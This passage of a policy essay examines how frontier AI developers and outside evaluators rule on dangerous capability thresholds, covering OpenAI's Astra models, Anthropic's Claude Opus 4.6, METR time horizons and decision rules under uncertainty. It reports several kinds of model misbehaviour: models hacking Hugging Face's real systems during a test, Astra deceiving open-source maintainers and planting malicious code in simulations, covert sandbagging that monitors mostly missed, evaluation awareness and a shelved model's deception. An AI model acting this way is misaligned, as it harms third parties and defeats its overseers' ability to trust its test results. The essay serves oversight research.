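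The two kinds of override also have different consequences. If the FDA rejects a drug that its advisers support, sick people may wait for a treatment that would have helped them. If it approves one that they oppose, some patients may take a useless or harmful drug, but the agency can narrow the label or the company can withdraw the product. It may be impossible to withdraw an AI model once its developer has published the weights or someone has stolen them. If an official wrongly halts a model, it stays on the developer's servers, and work can resume when the official admits the mistake. The delay could still do serious harm, especially if a less careful rival used it to take the lead.

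It should arguably be harder for officials to overrule an evaluator's warning than a clearance. An official might be able to order a short halt against an evaluator's advice, but would have to publish reasons and get a second official's agreement before clearing a model that the evaluator considered too dangerous. Halts ordered against advice would need to expire quickly, since an official could otherwise use them against a company for unrelated reasons.

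### OpenAI's June 2026 framework

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation dated 2 June, uses much of this view's language. It argues that no single company should decide the pace of AI innovation and that these choices belong to democratic governments. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine their abilities and safeguards and recommend changes.

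But CAISI could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

An FDA committee advises an agency that can keep a drug off the market, whereas CAISI would advise the company that develops the AI. OpenAI's plan therefore makes the evaluator an adviser but gives no official the power to decide. It is closer to the view that developers should rule and outsiders should review, except that developers could not refuse the review.

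OpenAI has some reasonable arguments against giving CAISI a veto. CAISI would take on difficult new work, and a veto might cause arbitrary delays if CAISI got it before it could test models well. OpenAI also wants several sources of expertise instead of a single gatekeeper. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, accepts that there is value in not placing one government censor between a company and a release. But in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's proposal, Khan (2026) concludes that the "mandatory" evaluation is closer to an advisory one.

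A developer that ignored CAISI would still face bad publicity before the release and possible liability afterwards. Khan thinks these pressures could work for most of the risks in the framework but not for the most catastrophic ones, because a lawsuit can't undo a biological attack. She also objects that the deadline would make the system weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. A House draft from the same period implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, and she expects the main difficulty to be paying for scarce experts.

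The developer would also have some influence over the questions. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure AI self-improvement, using measurements that the developers supply. Outsiders can hardly do this work without the companies' knowledge, but Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. The FDA's review of Biogen's drug aducanumab is a good reason to take that warning seriously. The FDA also needed the company's data and expertise, and it worked so closely with Biogen that the committee judging the drug received a briefing Biogen had partly written.

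An evaluation before release would also come late for a model that had crossed a threshold in training. OpenAI does propose that private organisations certified by CAISI periodically assess powerful internal models. They would report their findings to CAISI, which would pass its analysis to policymakers, but the proposal makes no one responsible for deciding whether to stop.

Eight days later, Anthropic published a plan under which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests, so the leading developers disagree about whether a government should have that power. Congress could bring OpenAI's version closer to the FDA's without giving CAISI a veto. OpenAI already suggests that the centre's director report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior official. Congress could have CAISI publish its findings and require that official to accept or reject them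 in writing before the developer released the model. Someone outside the company would then be responsible for ignoring a warning.

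## How developers have ruled on their own models

The argument for an outside ruling rests on the assumption that developers tend to decide in their own favour. Several decisions from 2026 help to test this. OpenAI ruled that its Astra model had crossed a Critical threshold, released it anyway, and a few weeks later gave up on releasing an updated version. Anthropic ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. These few cases from two companies can't prove much about developers in general, but they count against some of the simpler claims on both sides.

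### Two slowdowns in one summer

OpenAI slowed its work twice in the summer of 2026, for different reasons, and it is easy to confuse the two.

The first slowdown followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had been running several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, on a benchmark of hacking ability. It later explained that it had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. During the test, the models broke into Hugging Face's real systems. OpenAI's usual production safeguards were off for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, and the company believes they would have prevented the attack. Afterwards, OpenAI stopped research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release.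 That included some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part in the attack. The security failure prompted this pause, without any ruling that a threshold had been crossed.

The second slowdown did begin with a ruling. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from new test results that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The rest took less than four weeks:

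| Date (2026) | What OpenAI decided | What happened to the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | It cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | OpenAI pauses Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security rules, and delays the release |
| 18 August | Astra may be Critical | Many Astra and cyber workloads are still paused, and the largest planned training run is on hold |
| 28 August | The new safety and security requirements are in place | The large training run restarts |
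| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are good enough for release | Some smaller experimental runs are still on hold |
| 3 September | Astra can go out | Selected organisations get it first |

OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and the Critical finding as reasons for slowing down, so the hold on the largest run can't be clearly attributed to either one alone. Fortune (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. Nobody outside the company had to approve the plan. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

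On 7 August OpenAI was stricter than its framework required. It acted because it was unsure whether its model had crossed the threshold, though it could have waited for firm evidence. This is close to a rule-out standard, under which a developer takes precautions unless it can show that the model is below the threshold.

The later dates are less reassuring. OpenAI's framework requires a halt only once a model is Critical, and the company made that designation on 1 September, four days after restarting the large run and in the same announcement that declared the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI therefore never publicly held that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards fell short at the same time. Confirming a crossing may take weeks, and OpenAI may have spent those weeks building the safeguards it would need. But a company that can choose when to confirm a crossing can also wait until doing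 so would no longer require a halt, and the timetable would look the same.

### Was Astra really Critical?

The automated tests could not settle the question. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different one from memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a newer set of flaws, all made public after Astra's training data ended. While working on those, it found two previously unknown flaws.

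OpenAI's own experts then ran longer tests on real software. They gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and supervised it without offering hints. Astra built a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts noticed that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra found a way within 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

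The outside evidence was more mixed. The security firm Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one success, an attack on a popular open-source database that let Astra run its own code on the server. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

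The first description of a Critical model requires it to break into "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI's system card describes two such successes in detail, and the company's outside tester found none against targets at full strength. OpenAI could have made a respectable argument that Astra was only High, and outsiders would have struggled to prove it wrong. Its decision to rule Astra Critical is the best evidence so far that a developer can apply a vague threshold honestly.

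### The outsiders who tested Astra

At least nine outside organisations tested Astra before its release:

| Tester | What it examined | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | Whether Astra misbehaves, and whether monitors could follow its reasoning | Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 simulated runs, and had abilities that could help it evade monitoring |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs in one test, but often recognised that it was in a test |
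| Irregular | Cyber ability | It solved 86 of 226 challenges, none on a fully hardened target |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and safeguards | Two scores were the highest SecureBio had seen; the safeguarded version refused 83% of the requests it should have refused |
| Gray Swan | Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files | An attacker with 15 tries would succeed about 8.5% of the time, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
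| Four unnamed private firms | Jailbreaks | They found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one |

None of the external evaluators could withhold clearance. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the safeguards, and the company's leadership decided they were sufficient. The April 2025 framework had given no example safeguards for a Critical model, so leadership had a lot of room to decide what was sufficient.

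The testers also had little time. Apollo had three days, and UK AISI said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. UK AISI also could not finish its tests of how well monitors catch Astra when it works as an agent. Because the testers could not withhold clearance to get more time, they could only note what they had missed.

Apollo also cautioned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. The testing period was short, and Astra showed evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognised it was being tested, in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it was set to reason. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

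### The thresholds Astra did not cross

OpenAI also ruled that Astra was below the High threshold for AI self-improvement and below the Critical threshold for biology. These rulings attracted much less attention than the cyber one, and a mistake in this kind of ruling could mean that a model has crossed a threshold unnoticed.

The system card's section on self-improvement describes only OpenAI's own tests. In one, Astra fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from the company's research, each of which had taken experienced staff hours or days to solve. OpenAI said this was below its indicative threshold and noted that the hardest problems remained unsolved. The company may well be right about the threshold, but nobody outside it has published a check.

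Another finding in the same document makes all such rulings less certain. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model tried to underperform covertly. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) lists Astra's reduced openness to monitoring among the most important facts about the launch.

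There is no sign that Astra hid its abilities. It concealed its underperformance in these tests only when told to, and when OpenAI only mentioned that someone was watching its reasoning, the monitor did about as well as before. But a low score is now weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than it was for the previous model. This affects even independent judges, but it matters more when the developer is the judge, because the easiest response to weak evidence is to accept the convenient answer.

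### UK AISI's September result

On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In a supply-chain attack, someone plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.

UK AISI had found the behaviour before the release, and OpenAI had included it in the system card. The institute gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, the model invented identities to deceive the developers of an unrelated open-source project, made useful contributions to win their trust, and then wrote malicious code for the project. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated message.

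OpenAI's own test had the opposite result. OpenAI gave both models nearly impossible hacking tasks, with a tempting target nearby that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in about 55% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, and its case for release relied partly on Astra staying within its authorised scope.

Both results can be right, since small changes in a scenario can greatly change how a model behaves. When UK AISI stated more clearly that the internet was off limits, Astra misbehaved in only 2 of 500 pre-release runs. Astra also often suspected that the environment was simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected the model's behavior. Nobody has shown that Astra would do the same to a real project.

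Still, two tests of roughly the same fault gave opposite results on whether Astra behaved better than earlier models, and OpenAI, which wanted to release Astra, decided how much weight to give each. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that would have been more useful at launch: an absence of failures in its tests does not establish reliable behaviour elsewhere.

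UK AISI's result raises doubts about the ruling on safeguards, which let the release go ahead, but not about the ruling that Astra was Critical. OpenAI could reply that it had added monitoring to stop this kind of behaviour in real use, and that the model's own restraint was only one layer of protection. An outside judge might have accepted that, though probably after asking OpenAI to show that the monitoring worked in UK AISI's scenario.

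### GPT-6.1 Astra

Also on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated model planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it had been asked to do. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within authorised limits and the other whether it reported its actions accurately.

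OpenAI gave up a model that was weeks from launch because of its own tests, and there is no indication that a government or an evaluator forced it to. This was not a threshold ruling, because the problem was the model's behavior rather than its capabilities. But it is relevant to whether developers will act on their own tests when that means giving up a product.

The decision was probably a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than it seems. GPT-6 Astra was still available, so OpenAI kept its main product and gave up only an upgrade. Releasing a model that was worse at staying within authorised limits would also have been awkward while UK AISI was criticising Astra for exceeding them. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. Developers may make other rulings on unreleased models, strict or lenient, that the public never hears about.

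### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely. This ruling favoured the company and is harder to check. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that the company could no longer use them to rule out this ability, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. None of them thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better supporting software.

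The company acknowledged in the model's system card that such rulings increasingly depended on subjective judgement.

Asking the staff has much in its favor, since they know what a junior researcher at Anthropic does, had used the model for real work, and were unanimous. But they also worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and they probably knew the consequences of answering "yes". Anthropic chose the respondents and wrote the question. The group was also small. Even if it had been a random sample, a result of zero out of 16 would be compatible with about one in six of the staff disagreeing. Outsiders also can't easily repeat a survey of Anthropic's employees, as they could a benchmark.

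The ruling that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold may have made less difference to Anthropic than it appears. The company still published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, which was the main extra step that a crossing would have required. Later the same month, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, so a ruling that the model had crossed the threshold would soon have mattered less.

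### Honest or convenient?

On the favourable reading, developers have shown that they can be trusted with difficult decisions, because OpenAI ruled against its own interests over Astra. It announced its suspicions about the model the day after forming them. It declared Astra Critical even though the wording allowed it not to, held back its largest training run, shelved a nearly finished product, and published outside findings that made Astra look bad.

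On a sceptical reading, the rulings did the company little harm. The same company decided that Astra was Critical, that its safeguards were adequate and that training could resume. Only the Critical rating went against the company, and by the time it became official, the finding that the safeguards were adequate had made it nearly harmless. Less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release. The rating also helps advertise the model, since the people who defend computer networks want one that can find unknown flaws. A ruling that Astra was Critical and its safeguards were inadequate, with no date for trying again, would have done the company real harm.

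OpenAI ruled that its own model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was not safe enough, which is awkward for the sceptics. They can reply that OpenAI gave up little by doing so, but if they decide in hindsight that every sacrifice was small, no evidence could ever count in a developer's favour.

No developer is known to have had to decide whether its best model had crossed a threshold when saying yes would have stopped the model for six months while a rival caught up. The cases in this section are therefore a poor guide to what a developer would do in that situation, which is the one the argument for an outside judge is mainly about.

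The most useful way to improve the evidence would be to collect parallel rulings. Before a developer announced its decision, an independent panel would review the same evidence and secretly record its own. After a few years, the two sets of decisions could be compared. If the two sides disagreed ten times and the developer was more lenient every time, chance would be a poor explanation, since that would happen only about once in 1,000 times if each side were equally likely to be the more lenient one.

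Even a gap between the panel's rulings and the developer's would not prove bias, because the panel might simply be more cautious. Stronger evidence of bias would be a gap that widened when more money was at stake, such as just before a rival's launch. The panel's general caution should stay about the same at such times, while a developer that bends its judgement to suit its interests should bend it further.

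Test scores would be a second kind of evidence. In the Gujarat pollution trial, many of the false readings were just under the legal limit. If developers' results often fell slightly below their indicative thresholds, and independent testers got higher scores from the same models, that would suggest a similar problem. Each frontier developer releases too few models for this pattern to show up quickly, so someone would have to pool results from several developers and include models that were never released.

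OpenAI could provide some evidence now by publishing what the Safety Advisory Group recommended on Astra, which would let outsiders see whether leadership had softened the advice. It could also show when it wrote the requirements that its large training run had to meet. If they were final before anyone knew whether the run would meet them, the restart on 28 August looks like the result of passing a test that the company had set itself. If staff were still changing them that week, it looks more like a decision to resume that the company justified afterwards.

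## Whether the criteria can be fixed before the test

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI wrote the requirements for Astra's large training run before or after it knew the run would meet them. In medical research, the standard way to remove that kind of doubt is pre-registration.

Before a clinical trial enrols its first patient, the researchers write down which outcome they will judge the drug by, how many patients they need, how they will analyse the results and what would make them stop early. They put the main points in a public registry, with a date. Suppose researchers test a useless drug against twenty unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one outcome will look like a success is 64%, and researchers who choose their outcome afterwards can report that one in good faith. Researchers who have registered a plan may still run extra analyses,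 but readers can see which ones they added later.

Pre-registration doesn't force anyone to follow the plan. The FDA approved aducanumab after Biogen had stopped both trials early and then reanalysed the data. But pre-registration did let critics show that the favourable analysis came after the original plan had failed.

Pre-registered criteria for a threshold ruling would have to settle at least six things before testing began:

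- Which tests count, in which version, and which models have to take them.
- How hard the testers will work at elicitation, including the tools, the computing budget and any further training. A developer could otherwise get a low score by not trying very hard.
- The cut-off.
- What happens if the result is uncertain and its error range includes the cut-off.
- When the ruling is due, and whether work may continue if the evaluator misses the date.
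- Who may amend any of this, and whether an amendment can apply to a model that is already being tested.

OpenAI already chooses cut-offs for its automated tests in advance, but these only inform a holistic judgement. It has not fixed the criteria for that judgement in advance.

### A halt at two months

The LessWrong essay that criticised OpenAI's self-improvement threshold also offered a replacement, one of the few concrete numbers proposed so far. An independent body would order a halt when a model's 50% time horizon, as measured by METR, reached two months. The essay based this figure on a rough estimate of how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine learning conference would accept. It described the figure as somewhat arbitrary and possibly too permissive.

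A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled human, not how long the model spends on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the model's chance of success, p, falls as the human time, t, rises:

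log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here α reflects how capable the model is, and β reflects how quickly it gets worse as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

In November 2026, the best public models reached 27 hours, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Two months of full-time work is about 334 hours. The rest is simple:

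1. 334 hours is 12.4 times 27 hours.
2. Growing 12.4-fold takes about 3.6 doublings.
3. At 3.6 months each, that is about 13 months, which puts the halt in late December 2027.

The essay had hoped for about two years to prepare.

### Checking the inputs

"Two months" needs to be defined first. Working hours are the natural reading, because the essay compares the model with a researcher writing a paper. But a developer facing a halt would have an obvious reason to prefer round-the-clock time, which would put the cut-off at about 1,460 hours and delay the halt by nearly eight months.

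A rule also has to name the version of the test, because a new task set can change the readings. METR's previous set had 228 tasks, and METR warned that readings above 16 hours on it were unreliable. The November set adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A rough check suggests that the two sets may not give comparable readings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours on the old set in February. Nine months of growth at November's rate would have taken the best models to about 68 hours, but they reached 27 on the new set. The old reading may have been too high, growth may have been slower for part of the year, or an hour of the new tasks may be harder than an hour of the old ones. A halt set at a fixed number of hours would come almost five months sooner on a scale that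 put the best models at 68 hours than on one that put them at 27.

Even the human times are partly estimates. When METR introduced the old set, it acknowledged that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Timing people on two-month tasks would be very expensive. METR typically uses about four human attempts per task, so thirty tasks of 334 hours each would take about 40,000 hours, or twenty years of one person's work. An evaluator would probably have to rely on experts' estimates for much of the range that matters most.

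ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) tested how much errors in the human times could affect the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The level of the time horizons is therefore much less certain than their growth rate, which is fairly well established.

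Because growth is exponential, even a large error in the level moves the date by only a few months. If the best models were really at 54 hours instead of 27, one doubling would already have happened, and the halt would come 3.6 months earlier, in September 2027. At 13.5 hours, it would come 3.6 months later, in April 2028. An error by a factor of 2.3 moves the date by 4.3 months.

The same arithmetic applies to the cut-off, which weakens the complaint that two months is arbitrary. A one-month cut-off would bring the halt forward by 3.6 months, and a four-month cut-off would delay it by the same amount. That difference matters, but it is probably smaller than the delay that arguing about the number could cause after a model had reached it.

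A model could reach a time horizon of two months on METR's tasks and still be unable to write the conference paper that inspired the cut-off. METR's headline figures come from self-contained tasks that a computer can score, and METR has found that models do much worse when people judge their work as a whole. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) add, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that equal multiples don't always mean equal progress. On the old tasks, going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their statistical analysis found a steadier relationship between task length and difficulty at longer times, but the data stopped far short of two months.

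### How much doubt should stop the work

A single figure of 27 hours omits its error range, which can be very wide. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That interval spans about as many doublings as separate the best models of November 2026 from the two-month cut-off.

Suppose a later model scores 120 hours, with a range just as wide in proportion, from 53 to 660 hours. Under a rule-out standard, the evaluator would treat the model as over the threshold because the range includes 334 hours. If the evaluator instead had to prove a crossing, work would continue because the range also includes much lower figures. Evaluators who agreed on everything about the model could therefore reach opposite rulings if they applied different standards.

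Someone choosing between these standards can start from the harm each of the two possible mistakes would cause. Let P be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, F the harm from a false halt, and M the harm from a missed crossing.

- Halting is a mistake if the model has not crossed, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × F.
- Continuing is a mistake if the model has crossed, so its expected cost is P × M.

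Halting is better when P × M is greater than (1 − P) × F, which rearranges to:

P > F / (F + M)

If a false halt and a missed crossing are equally bad, the evaluator should order a halt when a crossing is more likely than not. If a missed crossing is twenty times as bad, the evaluator should order a halt when the probability of a crossing is above 1/21, or about 5%. An evaluator who demands 95% certainty before halting a model is acting as though a false halt were nineteen times as bad as a missed crossing. Few people would defend that weighting for a threshold meant to prevent thousands of deaths.

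In the 120-hour example, P is about 12% if the errors follow a bell curve on a doubling scale and nothing else is known about the model. That is enough for a halt if a missed crossing is twenty times as bad as a false halt. If it is only five times as bad, the evaluator would need 17%.

Here is when each rule would stop work if the November trend continued and the error range stayed as wide as it was for Opus 4.6:

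| Rule | Measured time horizon that triggers a halt | Approximate date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halt unless the whole range is below two months | 61 hours | Late March 2027 |
| Halt when P exceeds 5% | 78 hours | Early May 2027 |
| Halt when the central estimate reaches two months | 334 hours | Late December 2027 |
| Halt only when the whole range is above two months | 756 hours | Late April 2028 |

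How the rule treats uncertainty changes the date by 13 months, far more than the twofold measurement error did. It also affects whether the developer wants precise tests. If the evaluator needs proof, imprecise tests help the developer, because a wide range makes proof harder. Under the 5% rule, a developer whose model is really below the threshold benefits from precise tests. Halving the uncertainty would postpone the halt by almost four months, so the developer might gladly pay for better tests.

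The formula treats a halt as a single decision, although an evaluator could order two weeks of further testing, which would do much less harm than a false halt of a year. F grows if a careless rival is close behind. A tester can't measure F or M, but an elected official could set the ratio in advance and leave the evaluator to estimate P.

### Twofold and fivefold acceleration

The thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic use for automated AI research both depend on how much faster AI is improving. They differ in ways that affect whether anyone can measure a crossing:

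| | OpenAI's Critical threshold | Anthropic's threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed-up | Five times | Two times |
| Compared with | The pace in 2024 | The expected pace without significant AI help, and also the fastest sustained pace seen without it |
| What counts as progress | A generation of models, such as o1 to o3 | Overall AI capabilities |
| How long it must last | "Several months" | No fixed period, and an expected doubling also counts |
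| Role of AI | The model must cause the speed-up | Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause |

(Each company has an alternative test, based on whether AI could do its researchers' work.)

Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI about the arithmetic. It defines doubling as making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81, not 18. It also warns that doubling researchers' productivity may not double progress. OpenAI gives an example of a generation that takes four weeks, which implies a normal pace of about twenty weeks, but it doesn't define "generation".

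METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the best evidence on whether outsiders can measure such a speed-up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. If that range is roughly right, an evaluator could say fairly confidently that progress had not sped up fivefold, but not whether it had doubled. OpenAI's multiple is therefore easier to check, mainly because it is so high, but this also means OpenAI would not have to act until much later.

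METR's estimate shows why the method of analysis also needs to be fixed before the test. On an index that combines many benchmarks, METR's main figure was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. A judge who could choose the method after the test could therefore find almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling.

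Taken alone, the main figure implies roughly a 40% chance that the pace had at least doubled. Under the rule for weighing errors, Anthropic should treat the doubling as real if missing it would be more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. The automation condition would lower the probability of a crossing somewhat, although METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

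Anthropic had reached the opposite conclusion in August, when it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). It was less certain in the private version of the report. There it put the central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but also called it plausible that the company had passed two overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

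A gap of 0.03 is not meaningful when the error is this large. If Anthropic had stated beforehand how it would treat a result near the threshold, readers would know whether it had followed its rule. It had also amended this threshold on 8 July, one week before the date METR used to check whether the company's models had crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed its "early warning threshold". In a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

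### The case against fixed criteria

Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, because AI is changing too fast. It would rather require a strong argument for safety, based on the best evidence available at the time. It admits that this has a drawback, because one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

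Recent history strongly supports Anthropic's position. Opus 4.6 became too capable for most of Anthropic's automated research tests to measure, and nearly too capable for METR's old task set, a problem called saturation. A developer that had tied a pause to either set a year earlier would have had a rule but no usable measurement. METR's verdict on the July models also suggests that a model can cross a threshold while the risk is still low, and an automatic pause would not have accounted for that.

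Developers may also train their models to score higher or lower on a known test. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. Companies advertise their models' coding ability, so they have a reason to train on tasks like METR's. Time horizons might then rise faster than the abilities that make a model dangerous, which would lead to false halts. But if a high score could stop a training run, the developer would want a low one. It could leave the tested skills out of training while improving everything else, and a model that recognised the test might underperform without any help from its developer.

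Evaluators can make it harder for developers to tailor a model to the tests by keeping some of them secret. METR already adjusts its tools and prompts on a small set of development tasks, then scores the model on a separate, larger set. An evaluator could also publish a digital fingerprint of the secret tests in advance, a short code that would change if anyone altered the files. Outsiders could later confirm that nobody had swapped the tests, without having seen them beforehand. But a model usually runs on its developer's computers, so the developer may learn something about the secret tests each time they are run, and the evaluator has to keep writing new ones.

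The obvious answer to saturation is to revise the tests on a schedule, but the revisions must be frequent. Time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year, so an annual update would often come too late. The evaluator should also run some models on both the old and new tests so that scores can be converted between them. METR did this for Opus 4.5 in January 2026, when it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. The top of the model's error range fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Each revision should take effect before testing of the next model begins, so that the testers cannot change the criteria after seeing its result.

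For some dangers, no number will be good enough, but the evaluator can still fix the procedure. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and thought its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. Before anyone replied, Anthropic could have agreed with an outsider on the wording, the respondents and the number of "yes" answers that would count as a warning. A panel judging a developer's safety argument could work similarly. Its members would each write down a probability before discussing the case, and a rule made in advance would set how to combine their answers and what level required a halt.

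The objection is therefore strong against a permanent number but much weaker if the number has an expiry date. It also applies mainly to the choice of tests and cut-offs. Anthropic could pre-register now how much doubt it will accept, when a ruling is due and who may change the rules, because it doesn't need to know next year's best evaluation to decide these.

### Who should write them

The most detailed evidence on what experts think comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to +2, and 166 took part.

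| Statement | Average agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | +1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | +1.54 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted several groups to set thresholds together. The idea that companies should set them alone was the least popular of the 98 statements, and outside verification was the most popular. Both results count against the current arrangement, in which OpenAI and Anthropic write and amend their own thresholds.

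The survey gives much less support to an automatic pause. The second most divisive statement was about whether capability thresholds should determine if development pauses, and 22% of respondents were neutral on it. Nearly a third were neutral on whether thresholds should be numerical, the highest share for any statement. Schuett and colleagues caution that asking so many questions about thresholds may have implied that thresholds were a good idea. The experts answered almost two years before OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, and some may now see both questions differently.

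## What an outside evaluator must be able to see

The experts in the 2024 survey wanted outsiders to be able to verify thresholds, but an outsider can't verify much from a developer's test report, because the same score can have several explanations. Suppose a model failed 95 of 100 hacking tasks. It may lack the ability, but it may also have refused the tasks, had poor tools or failed on purpose. A high score can also mislead, if the model had memorized the answers from its training data or found a way to cheat. The report may also describe a weaker model than the one the developer's own staff are using. Whoever rules on a threshold needs enough access to determine which explanation is correct.

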